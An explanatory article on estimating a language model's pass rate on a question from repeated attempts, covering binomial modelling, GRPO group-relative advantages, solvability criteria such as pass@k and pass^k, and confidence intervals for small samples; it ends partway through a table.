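# Estimating whether a language model can solve a question from repeated attempts, and using the estimate as a training reward

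## Repeated attempts, pass rates and group-relative training

A large language model often gives different answers to the same question. If a model tries a mathematics problem eight times and gets it right twice, the fraction 2/8 estimates its chance of getting the problem right on any single try. Researchers first used such fractions to score models on tests, and now also use them to train models. In a widely used family of methods, the fraction of right answers among a handful of tries determines how strongly training reinforces the right answers and discourages the wrong ones.

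An *attempt* here means one complete response, including any reasoning the model writes before its answer. Researchers also call it a rollout, a sample or a completion.

### Why the same model gives different answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, and appends it to the text. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. A low temperature favours the most probable tokens, a higher one makes unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn, and a temperature of zero always selects the most probable token. In a long solution, one unusual draw near the start can lead to a different method and a different final answer.

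On ordinary servers, a language model can give different answers to the same question even at temperature zero, where it is supposed to always pick the most probable token. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 placed Feynman's birth in Queens and 8 in New York City. The texts differed because computers round as they add, so the total can change slightly with the order of additions. That order depends on how many requests the server is handling at once, and a tiny difference can change which token is most probable. With routines that keep the order fixed, all 1,000 texts were identical. A model's pass rate on a question can therefore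 be strictly between 0 and 1 even at temperature zero.

### What a grader does

A grader marks each attempt, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong. For mathematics problems with a known result, a short program compares the model's final answer with a reference. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (Koyluoglu, 2026) gives a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else. For programming tasks, the grader runs the code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced 164 Python problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each, and counted an attempt as correct only if it passed the tests.

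Free-form answers are harder to check, and the grader is often another language model. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, a benchmark of questions about images and videos, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave a judge model the question, a human-written reference answer and a list of criteria. An attempt passed only if the judge found that it met every criterion. When they re-graded five models with judges from three companies, each pair of judges agreed on more than 95% of items, but one judge was stricter than the main one by 2.4 points on average, so a pass rate depends on the grader as well as the model.

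A correct mark also doesn't show how the model reached its answer. Guo and colleagues re-ran their strongest model without the images and videos. It still passed 67 of the 522 tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 4 all three times. The passes were concentrated in questions with two possible answers, where a guess is often right.

### Attempts as coin flips

Hold everything fixed: the model, the wording of the question, the sampling settings, the grader. Each attempt then starts from the same text with fresh random draws, and the model has no access to its other attempts. Nothing carries over from one to the next, and the chance of a correct mark is the same every time. Those are the conditions for treating attempts as flips of a biased coin, and Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, model them in exactly this way. The coin's bias is the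 *true pass rate*, written p: the probability that the grader marks one attempt correct. If the model makes G attempts, the number of correct ones follows the binomial distribution:

probability of exactly k correct = C(G, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ᴳ⁻ᵏ

Here C(G, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the G attempts succeed.

If the model could read its earlier failures before trying again, the attempts would no longer be independent. Raising the temperature partway through would change p. Each question also has its own p. Chen and colleagues show three of their programming problems, which the same model solves in a single attempt with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. An average score over a whole test hides such differences. A score of 50% could come from a model that solves every question half the time, or from one that always solves half the questions and never solves the rest.

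Nobody sees p directly. What an experimenter sees is the *observed pass rate*, written p̂, which is the number of correct attempts divided by the number of attempts. Take eight attempts at one question with two correct, an example that will recur. The observed pass rate is 2/8, or 0.25. The true rate might well be something else:

| If the true pass rate p were | chance of exactly two correct in eight |
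| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 15% |
| 0.25 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.002% |

Two correct answers in eight attempts make it very unlikely that a model nearly always solves the problem, but this result does little to distinguish a model that succeeds one time in ten from one that succeeds half the time. A model with a true success rate of exactly 0.25 would get exactly two of eight independent attempts right less than a third of the time, so the observed rate will usually miss the true rate by at least one attempt.

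Measured pass rates vary in the same way. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) split 48 attempts at each task into six blocks of eight and compared how many attempts in each block met each grading criterion. Two blocks gave the same count for only 61% to 77% of criteria, depending on the dataset. Koyluoglu sorted mathematics problems into nine bins by how many of eight attempts were correct, and found that using sixteen attempts instead moved 34% of the problems to a different bin.

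### Reinforcement learning with graded answers

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a question and the grader scores the attempt. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its token probabilities, so that the tokens of high-scoring attempts become slightly more probable and those of low-scoring attempts slightly less. The adjusted model then attempts the next batch of questions. This method requires a way to check answers, but no written solutions for the model to copy. When a program checks the answers, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. An attempt's *advantage* is its signed weight in the adjustment. The sign determines whether the attempt becomes more or less likely in future, and the size determines by how much.

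The raw mark of 1 or 0 makes a poor advantage because it would reinforce every correct attempt equally, whether the model nearly always or almost never succeeds at that question, and would put no direct pressure on the wrong ones. Training therefore usually subtracts a baseline, an estimate of the model's expected score. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), takes its baseline from a second network called a value model. According to *DeepSeekMath* (2024), this network is typically about as large as the model being trained, so it requires a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train well, because it has to estimate a value at every token, while the score is usually given only at the end.

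### The group-relative advantage

*DeepSeekMath* introduced an alternative, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the value model and lets the attempts at a question serve as each other's baseline. For each question the procedure is short:

1. Sample a group of G attempts from the current model.
2. Have the grader give each attempt i a reward rᵢ.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward, r̄, from each reward.
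4. Divide the result by the group's standard deviation, s, which measures how spread out the rewards are.

The advantage of attempt i is therefore

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

*Group-relative training* refers to methods that score an attempt against the others at the same question. All of them require some version of step 3. Step 4 is optional, and the variant Dr. GRPO leaves it out (*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, 2026).

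When a correct attempt gets a reward of 1 and an incorrect one gets 0, the group's mean reward is the fraction of correct attempts, so the baseline is the observed pass rate.

In the running example r̄ is 0.25, so a correct attempt has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and a wrong one has 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The two correct attempts total +1.5 and the six wrong ones −1.5, so the advantages sum to zero, as they do in any group. The standard deviation of 0/1 rewards is √(p̂(1 − p̂)), which here is √0.1875 ≈ 0.433. Dividing the advantages by this gives +1.73 for each correct attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one.

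Published values may be 1.62 and −0.54 instead, because the standard deviation can be computed by dividing by G or by G − 1, and researchers have not settled on one. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) divides by G, which makes a correct attempt's advantage the square root of the number of wrong attempts over the number of correct ones, here √(6/2) = 1.73. Koyluoglu and *ThinkPrior* (2026) divide by G − 1, and *ThinkPrior* does so because it matches the training code.

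| Attempt | Reward | Mean subtracted | Divided by s (G version) | Divided by s (G − 1 version) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| each of the 2 correct | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 | +1.62 |
| each of the 6 wrong | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 | −0.54 |

The choice hardly matters in practice. With groups of eight, the two versions differ by the same 7% in every group with mixed results, so switching between them has much the same effect as slightly changing the training step size.

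In the basic form of GRPO, every token of an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. If a correct solution contains a clumsy detour, the detour is reinforced at +1.73 like the rest of the solution. *DeepSeekMath* uses two safeguards to keep updates modest. Clipping limits how much an update can gain by changing a token's probability, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting away from a reference copy of itself. Some later experiments omit the penalty. If all eight attempts get the same mark, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the group provides no training signal from its rewards.

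An error in measuring the pass rate also becomes an error in the training weights. Yang and colleagues define the ideal advantage, before any division, as the reward minus the true pass rate p, and treat the group's version as an estimate of it. If p is 0.1, the ideal advantage is +0.9 for a correct attempt and −0.1 for a wrong one. If p is 0.5, the values are +0.5 and −0.5. The group with two correct attempts in eight gives +0.75 and −0.25 in both cases, because its advantages are calculated from the observed rate p̂ instead of p.

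### Where the two lines of work meet

Repeated sampling developed as a measurement in code generation. When Chen and colleagues introduced OpenAI's Codex model, they adopted a measure from earlier work called pass@k, which is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. Codex solved 28.8% of their problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. To make their estimates less noisy, they drew 200 attempts per problem, counted the correct ones, and computed pass@k from the count. They used the attempts only to measure the model, which stayed fixed.

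GRPO used groups of attempts for a different purpose, to save memory. *DeepSeekMath* trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 144,000 mathematics questions, sampling 64 attempts at each and scoring them with a learned reward model rather than a 0/1 check. It also used repeated attempts to evaluate the model. After training, the most common answer among K attempts was right more often, but pass@K did not improve. *DeepSeekMath* attributes this to training making correct answers more frequent among those the model could already produce, rather than improving its underlying ability.

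Since then 0/1 rewards have become common, and groups have shrunk, often to around eight attempts. Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues (2026), in *Prompts Live on an Arc*, train on 256 questions per update with eight attempts at each, for 300 updates. Each update therefore yields 256 observed pass rates with no extra sampling. *ROAM-GRPO* (2026) applies the pass@k formula of Chen and colleagues to the training group itself, with the group's G attempts in place of their 200. Koyluoglu measures pass rates before training, using eight attempts by a small Qwen3 model at each of 37,970 mathematics problems. The model failed all eight attempts on 34.3% of the problems and got all eight right on 17.1%, which leaves about half with mixed results like those of the running example.

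Unlike testing, training changes the model between measurements. Okonkwo and colleagues define the pass rate as a probability under the model's current parameters, so each update slightly changes the pass rate being measured, and results from different stages of training can't simply be added together. There may be few results to add anyway. In Koyluoglu's runs of 250 updates, the average problem came up between 0.03 and 0.21 times, so most problems that came up at all were measured with only one group of attempts.

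## What it means to say that a model can solve a question

A pass rate is a number between 0 and 1, but the claim that a model can solve a question is either true or false. Researchers therefore have to choose a threshold pass rate for counting a question as solvable, and they choose different ones. As a result, two people can agree on a model's exact pass rate for a question and still disagree about whether the model can solve it.

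### Five criteria

The weakest criterion asks only that success is possible:

p > 0

On a multiple-choice question this is too generous, because a pure guesser meets it. One remedy, which Schumann and Riezler (2025) use in *Boosting Process-Correct CoT Reasoning by Modeling Solvability of Multiple-Choice QA*, is to require more than the chance level, which with m options means

p > 1/m

Researchers can also pick a threshold τ, such as 0.5, and require

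p ≥ τ

*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a whole test with Cover@τ, the fraction of questions on which the model's pass rate is at least τ.

Two more criteria concern a series of k independent attempts. All k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the probability of at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

*τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced a counterpart, pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k"), for the probability that every one of the k attempts succeeds:

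pass^k = pᵏ

With a single attempt, pass@k and pass^k both equal p. If p is strictly between 0 and 1, pass@k approaches 1 and pass^k approaches 0 as k grows. Since both are probabilities, deciding whether a model can solve a question requires choosing a minimum probability as well as a value of k. Many researchers don't set a minimum probability. They sample k attempts once and count the question as solved if any of them passes.

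Suppose a model gets a five-option question right one time in twenty, so p = 0.05.

| Criterion | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p > 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| p > 1/5 | no | no | no |
| p ≥ 0.5 | no | no | no |
| at least one success (pass@k) | 5% | 40% | 99.4% |
| success every time (pass^k) | 5% | 1 in 10 trillion | about 10⁻¹³⁰ |

The top three rows depend on p but not on k. The chance of at least one success passes 50% at the 14th attempt. The second row also depends on the chance level. If the question had a thousand equally likely answers instead of five, a pass rate of 0.05 would be fifty times chance, and that row would change to yes.

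The choice of criterion can also change which of two models looks better. Suppose two models both average 50% and get ten attempts per question. A model that solves every question half the time has a pass@10 of 99.9% and a pass^10 of 0.1%, while one that always solves the same half of the questions scores 50% on both. The ranking of real models can change too. On five kinds of mathematics problem that differed from the training problems, Dragoi and colleagues found that a model trained with GRPO reached a pass rate of 0.2 on 22.7% of problems, against 20.3% for a model trained with a variant called GSPO. At a threshold of 0.8, the GSPO model did better, with 15.4% against 12.0%.

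They also derive an exact link between the two measures. Averaged over a test,

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹ · Cover@τ dτ

Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds. At k = 1 every threshold counts equally, but at k = 100 thresholds below 0.05 carry 99.4% of the weight, so the score depends very little on whether the model is reliable.

### Why "above zero" is nearly empty

A language model's token probabilities come from the softmax function, which makes every one greater than zero. Every finite text that the generation rules allow therefore has a positive probability, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash*. This includes a correct solution to any question that has one, so practically every model can solve practically every question by the criterion p > 0.

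Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, concede that even drawing tokens uniformly at random would eventually produce a correct solution. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, however, the probability of producing one particular 200-token solution this way is 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so p > 0 is uninformative. The main exception to p > 0 is almost as uninformative, because some sampling settings discard unlikely tokens before the draw, which can make p exactly zero for reasons that have little to do with the question.

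When answers are short, a model needs far fewer attempts to succeed by luck. Dragoi and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on probability problems whose test set had only 30 possible answers. The model answered every problem correctly at least once within 8,192 attempts per problem.

Wu and colleagues call a question accessible if p, the probability that one attempt succeeds, exceeds a small positive resolution ε rather than zero, under stated sampling settings. The number of attempts determines what resolution an experiment can achieve. The probability of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so a question with p far below 1/n will rarely produce one. If p is 0.001, a hundred attempts produce a success about 10% of the time, a thousand attempts about 63%, and 8,192 attempts almost always. An experiment can test whether a model has "at least a 50% chance of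 success within 100 attempts at temperature 0.6", but not whether a question is "solvable in principle".

The number of attempts allowed can also determine which of two models solves more questions. Wu and colleagues compared a 1.5-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning on puzzles about counting legs. With one attempt per puzzle, the trained model solved 28% of the puzzles and the original solved 4%. With 1,024 attempts per puzzle, the original solved 40% and the trained model solved 30%.

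A success that rare sometimes still counts as solving the question. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to school-level problems that an untrained model got right less than 5% of the time. For 24 of 25 such problems, at least one attempt had reached the answer by valid reasoning. A low pass rate can therefore come from a real but rarely used ability or from guessing, and p alone isn't enough to tell which.

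### Too hard for this model, or impossible

In *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models ten attempts at each of 156 circuit-design problems. If all ten of a model's attempts failed, they classed the problem as unsolvable for that model and attributed the failure to a knowledge gap that more sampling could not fix. Ten attempts are too few to support that conclusion, because a model with a pass rate of 0.05 on a problem fails all ten 60% of the time. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that more attempts could move some problems into the solvable class.

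Pooling results across models is more informative. The weakest model never solved 111 of the problems, but at least one other model solved 105 of those. The best model never solved eight, and other models solved only two of those. No model solved the other six. Liu and colleagues attribute these failures to complex reasoning over time or non-standard specifications, but one of the six only requires eight D flip-flops, a basic memory element that takes a few lines of code, so a fault in the question or its test seems more likely.

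A single success by any model shows that a question has an answer the grader accepts, but failures, however many, don't show that it has none. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces UnsolvableQA, a dataset that mixes solvable questions with contradictory ones, to study questions that have no solution.

One problem in UnsolvableQA defines N as the greatest four-digit number for which changing any one digit to 1 gives a multiple of 7. Dividing N by 1000 gives a quotient Q and a remainder R, and the problem asks for their sum. With only these conditions, N is 5694, Q is 5 and R is 694, so the answer is 699. The UnsolvableQA version also requires N and Q + R to leave the same remainder when divided by 7. They leave 3 and 6, so the problem has no solution, but a solver finds this out only after working through most of it.

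Peng and colleagues made the mathematics problems in several steps:

1. They took problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and kept those that a strong DeepSeek reasoning model could solve.
2. The model planned a contradiction, either by adding a condition that conflicts with the others or by altering a reasoning step so that it violates a mathematical axiom.
3. A model then wrote a new problem around the plan, in the style and at the difficulty of the original.
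4. DeepSeek-R1 looked for the contradiction from the problem text alone. If it missed it, it got the plan as well and judged again.
5. Peng and colleagues kept only problems that passed this check, and verified the final test set by hand.

The fallback in step 4 is a weak point because a model that has just read where the contradiction is supposed to be may simply agree. The hand check guards against this in the test set.

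For puzzles they could do better, because a program can prove that no solution exists. In Game24, where the player combines given numbers to make 24, their program tries every expression using exact fractions. For mazes, it puts an obstacle at a junction that the valid paths share, then searches to confirm that the exit cannot be reached. Logic solvers check the graph puzzles and the number-grid puzzle Hitori. The test set has 458 solvable and 441 unsolvable questions, and the training set has 348 solvable and 289 unsolvable.

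If a grader accepts only valid solutions, p is exactly zero for a contradictory question, and eight attempts give 0/8. A solvable question with p = 0.001 also gives 0/8 more than 99% of the time, and 0/100 about 90% of the time. More attempts without a success lower the plausible values of p but never rule out every value above zero, so sampling alone can't tell the two questions apart. The labels in UnsolvableQA come instead from how Peng and colleagues built the questions and from exhaustive search.

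Asking the model directly is an unreliable way to identify contradictory questions. Peng and colleagues, who use the dataset to train models to flag contradictions, count "unsolvable" as the correct answer to these questions. Gemini 3 solved 95% of the solvable competition problems in the test set but flagged only 21% of the contradictory ones.

### Three hard cases

If a model with partial knowledge correctly rules out three of five options and picks at random between the other two, p = 0.5. This is well above the chance level of 0.2 and just meets a threshold of 0.5, and pass@10 is 99.9%, yet the model has never worked out the answer. Only pass^10 is low, at 0.1%, but it would be just as low for a model that fully solves the question in half its attempts and makes a slip in the rest. No criterion based on p can distinguish these two models. Asking for a written answer without giving the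 options probably would, because the first model could no longer rely on elimination.

**A tempting wrong option.** Suppose the model chooses a plausible wrong option in nearly every attempt, so p drops to 0.05. Its pass@10 is then 40%, compared with 89% for random guessing among five options. The above-chance criterion treats this model the same as one that guesses blindly, although they fail for different reasons. Blind guessing suggests that the model knows nothing useful about the question, whereas a rate far below chance suggests a specific mistake, which a change of wording might remove. The model's pass@100 is 99.4%, so the question would still count as solved if enough attempts were allowed.

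**A solution that needs a hint.** Suppose a model finds the right opening step in 1% of attempts and finishes correctly in 90% of those. If no other opening works, its pass rate p is 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009. With the opening step supplied, the pass rate is 0.9. If the two probabilities were swapped, p would still be 0.009, but the hint would raise the pass rate only to 0.01. A hint makes a new question with its own p, so success with the hint doesn't show that the model can solve the original, but it does show where the difficulty lies. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) uses this distinction to study why reinforcement learning narrows the range of solutions a model finds on arithmetic tasks. Training mostly made the model less likely to start on alternative solutions, and did not damage its ability to carry them out.

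### Which criterion for which purpose

In deployment, the right measure depends largely on whether anything checks the answer before it takes effect. If unit tests can pick out the one good program among many, pass@k describes what a user gets. An agent that changes a customer's booking has no such check, and for this kind of work *τ-bench* proposes pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. This standard is strict, because a 90% chance of 20 successes in a row requires a pass rate of about 99.5%.

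Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, measured the gap on 507 business tasks with 20 attempts at each.

| Model | Average pass rate | All 20 attempts succeed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5 leads Kimi-K3 by 9 points on single attempts and by 30 on repeated success. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once on 89.4% of the tasks, so judged by pass@20 alone, it would seem close to solving the whole benchmark. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a test of coding agents, pass@3 scores are two to three times as high as pass^3 scores. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) recommends treating the two measures as optimistic and pessimistic bounds on an agent's performance.

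Risk assessment requires a very low threshold, or pass@k with k as large as the number of attempts people will make. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in a million, the probability of at least one dangerous answer in a million such requests is 63%. Measuring probabilities this small by sampling takes a very large number of samples. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) instead searches through the most probable continuations to estimate how likely a model is to reproduce its training text. This gives a lower bound on the total probability, which can be compared with a small threshold.

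Training on a question requires, in practice, at least one correct attempt among those sampled, because otherwise there is no correct solution to reinforce. At p = 0.05, a group of eight attempts contains a correct one 34% of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses pass@k to sort problems into those the model already solves, those it barely solves after many attempts, and those it never solves. This sorting applies only to the current model. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that pass@k neither predicts nor bounds what the model can achieve after training. When Liu and colleagues trained one of their models further on circuit design, the share of problems it solved at least once in ten attempts rose from 78.2% to 84.0%.

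## How many attempts a stable estimate needs

With eight attempts, an observed pass rate can easily be 20 points away from the true one. Halving the error takes four times as many attempts. The right number of attempts depends on what the estimate is for, and above all on how small a pass rate it has to detect.

### The standard error

Score each attempt 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. A single score has mean p. Its variance, the average squared distance from that mean, is

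p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Variances of independent attempts add up, so the number of correct answers in n attempts has variance np(1 − p). Turning the count into a fraction means dividing by n, which divides the variance by n². The square root of the result is the *standard error*, the typical distance between p̂ and p:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If n is large enough, p̂ roughly follows a normal distribution and falls within 1.96 standard errors of p in 95% of experiments. For a margin of h on either side, set 1.96 × SE equal to h and solve for n:

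n = 3.84 × p(1 − p)/h²

The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, so that case needs the most attempts. It takes about 96 attempts to get within 10 points, 384 to get within 5, and 9,600 to get within 1. Eight attempts give a margin of 35 points.

| True pass rate p | attempts for ±10 points | attempts for ±5 points | attempts for ±20% of p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 96 | 384 | 96 |
| 0.25 | 72 | 288 | 288 |
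| 0.1 | 35 | 138 | 864 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 15 | 9,508 |

Measuring rare successes usefully takes many more attempts than the middle columns suggest, as the last column shows. A margin of 10 points is useless when p is one point. Whether p is 0.01 or 0.001 matters a lot to anyone planning to sample a thousand attempts, and telling such values apart requires a margin that shrinks along with p. The 4 in the bottom row is wrong even for the margin it assumes, because four attempts at p = 0.01 nearly always produce no successes, and the normal distribution describes that poorly.

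### Intervals for two correct answers in eight

In practice p is unknown, so the simplest interval substitutes p̂ for p in the formula. For two correct answers in eight, the standard error is √(0.25 × 0.75/8) = 0.153, and the interval runs from −0.05 to 0.55, even though a pass rate can't be negative.

The Wilson interval fixes this by using each candidate p's own standard error. It contains every p for which

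|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Solving that quadratic for two successes in eight attempts gives an interval from 0.07 to 0.59. The exact interval, due to Clopper and Pearson, does not use the normal distribution. It contains every p that gives at least a 2.5% chance of two or fewer successes and at least a 2.5% chance of two or more, and it runs from 0.03 to 0.65. It is wider because it guarantees at least 95% coverage for every p, while the coverage of Wilson's interval is only close to 95% on average.

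A Bayesian calculation starts from a prior, a distribution over p held before seeing any attempts. With a uniform prior, which treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely, s successes in n attempts lead to the posterior distribution

Beta(s + 1, n − s + 1), with mean (s + 1)/(n + 2)

The running example gives a Beta(3, 7) posterior, with mean 0.3, standard deviation 0.14, and a central 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.60. We can also use the posterior to answer the solvability questions directly. Given this prior, the probability that p is at least 0.5 is 9%, and the probability that it is above 0.2, the chance level of a five-option question, is 74%.

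| Method | 2 correct in 8 | 0 correct in 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal approximation | −0.05 to 0.55 | 0 to 0 |
| Wilson | 0.07 to 0.59 | 0 to 0.32 |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 0.03 to 0.65 | 0 to 0.37 |
| Beta posterior, uniform prior | 0.07 to 0.60 | 0.003 to 0.34 |

For two correct answers in eight attempts, the three usable methods give similar intervals, all more than 50 percentage points wide. With 24 correct in 96, the same observed rate, the Wilson interval narrows to between 0.17 and 0.35.

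The normal approximation does worst in the right-hand column. When every attempt fails, p̂ and its estimated standard error are both 0, so the interval shrinks to a single point. For small p, this is common. A model with p = 0.05 fails all eight attempts 66% of the time, so the 95% interval misses the true value in at least 66% of experiments. The interval also shrinks to a point when p is near 1 and every attempt succeeds. Even when some attempts succeed and others fail, a symmetric interval fits poorly near either end, because p̂ can't go below 0 or above 1 and its distribution is therefore lopsided.

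*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) recommends Bayesian intervals for this reason. It cites Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, who found that intervals based on the normal approximation are badly calibrated for language-model tests with fewer than a few hundred data points.

### When every attempt fails

For zero successes, the upper bound takes one line. A model with pass rate p fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Any p that makes this probability less than 5% is hard to reconcile with the result, so the one-sided 95% upper bound is the p that makes it exactly 5%:

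(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on p | posterior mean of p, uniform prior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 31% | 10% |
| 16 | 17% | 5.6% |
| 32 | 9% | 2.9% |
| 128 | 2.3% | 0.77% |
| 8,192 | 0.037% | 0.012% |

(The exact interval's upper end for 0 in 8 was 37%, not 31%, because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% for error on each side.) For more than about 30 attempts, 3/n is a good approximation of the one-sided bound, known as the rule of three. Likewise, eight successes in eight attempts show only that p is above 69%.

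A group of eight failures is thus compatible with a model that solves the question nearly a third of the time. Training schemes that reward abstention when every attempt in a group fails may therefore reward it on questions the model can sometimes solve.

Chang (2026), in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models*, turns the formula around. To conclude that p is below some small tolerance ε with a 5% risk of error, one needs

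n ≥ log(0.05)/log(1 − ε)

failures in a row. Five are enough to rule out p ≥ 0.5, and 14 to show that a model does worse than chance on a five-option question. Ruling out p ≥ 0.01 takes 299, and p ≥ 0.005 takes 598.

Failures alone never prove that p is zero. They can at most support what Chang calls a "practical zero", meaning that p is below a tolerance chosen beforehand. After n failures and no successes, the posterior mean is (0 + 1)/(n + 2), which is positive for every n.

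The table also applies to one question chosen in advance. Someone who runs a thousand questions and picks out the ones with no successes needs a looser bound, because with so many questions a few unlucky records are almost certain. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, study this problem for species, mutations and other categories that have not yet turned up in a sample. The mathematics carries over if each question counts as a category and a correct answer counts as a sighting. With M questions and n attempts at each, the bound

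log(M/α)/n

holds for all the unsolved questions together with probability at least 1 − α. For 1,000 questions, 128 attempts and α = 0.05, it is 7.7% instead of 2.3%.

Colombi and colleagues warn that the bound loses its guarantee if M is replaced with the number of questions that actually went unsolved, which is usually much smaller. For example, suppose all 1,000 questions have p = 0.06. There is a 30% chance that at least one of them fails all 128 attempts. When that happens, usually only one does, and correcting for one question gives a bound of 2.3%, well below the true 6%, so the "95%" bound is wrong 30% of the time. To improve the bound, they instead replace M with an effective number of questions estimated from all the success counts, so that questions with very few successes contribute as well as those with none.

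### Giving all-failed problems another 128 attempts

Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) encountered this kind of selection with real problems in *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, when testing whether hints from a small model could help a larger one, a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters, solve mathematics problems it could not solve alone. They gave the larger model 128 attempts at each problem in a public dataset and selected 1,000 problems on which every attempt had failed. They then sampled the same model again without hints, in ten batches of 128 attempts per problem. On average, it solved 19.4% of these supposedly unsolvable problems at least once per batch, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points across batches. Pooling all 1,280 attempts per problem gave 19.5%.

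The model had not changed. If each attempt at a problem has a small chance p of success, the chance that all 128 attempts fail, so that the problem passes the filter, is (1 − p)¹²⁸. The chance that the next 128 attempts include at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)¹²⁸. At p = 0.005, these chances are 53% and 47%. If 500 of 1,000 problems were impossible for the model and the other 500 had p = 0.005, all the impossible ones would pass the filter, along with about 263 of the others. A second round of 128 attempts would solve about 125 of those 263, or 16% of all the problems that passed.

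The filter selects partly for difficulty and partly for bad luck, and the bad luck doesn't carry over to new attempts, an effect called regression to the mean. Problems with p around 0.0054 contribute most to it, because the model has an even chance of failing all of the first 128 attempts and then an even chance of solving the problem at least once in the next 128. Easier problems rarely pass the filter, and harder ones are rarely solved afterwards.

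If an experimenter selects problems with zero successes, applies a new method and compares the result with zero, a method that does nothing will seem to raise pass@128 from 0% to about 19%. Labiad and colleagues avoided this by also giving the unaided model fresh attempts. In their main comparison, the unaided model solved 19.0% of the problems and the model with hints from their trained hint-writer solved 39.2%, so the hints added about 20 points, not the 39 that a comparison with zero would have shown.

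Their data also test the uniform prior. After 0 successes in 128 attempts, that prior implies a 50% chance of at least one success in the next 128, but the observed figure was 19.5%. Jeffreys's prior, which Chang uses for smoothing, puts more weight on values near 0 and 1. It implies 29%, which is closer but still too high. Hard problems have smaller pass rates than either prior implies. The average p in the set was 0.23%, under a third of the 0.77% posterior mean in the table above. A prior fitted to many questions should do better, and methods for predicting success at larger budgets rely on this kind of pooling.

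By the formula behind the first table, measuring a pass rate as small as p = 0.0023 directly to within a fifth of its value takes more than 40,000 attempts at a single problem. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, sampled on this scale to study how pass@k grows with training computation. They used the Pythia family of models, the smallest of which has only 14 million parameters and rarely solves anything. They estimated pass@k for k as high as 10,000 by applying the formula of Chen and colleagues to more than k attempts per problem. To keep the computation manageable, they used only 128 of the benchmark's 8,500 school-level word problems, which still required over 1.28 million answers from each version of each model.

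### One question or a whole benchmark

Schaeffer and colleagues needed to see rare successes, so it made sense for them to use fewer questions and more attempts per question. That is usually the wrong choice for estimating an ordinary average score.

Suppose a benchmark has M questions and a model makes n attempts at each. If the only concern is how the model does on these particular questions, the squared standard error of its average score is

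(average of p(1 − p) over the questions)/(M × n)

The average over M questions uses all M × n attempts, so a few attempts per question can be enough to estimate it. With 500 questions at p = 0.5 and eight attempts each, the 95% margin of error is 1.5 points for the average and 35 points for each question.

If the questions stand in for a larger set of similar questions, there is a second source of error, because another set might have been easier or harder. This adds a term to the squared standard error:

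(variance of p between questions)/M

There is no n in this term, so no number of further attempts at the same questions reduces it. Take questions of which half have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.1:

| Design | total attempts | SE for one question | SE for the average on these questions | SE for the average on questions like these |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
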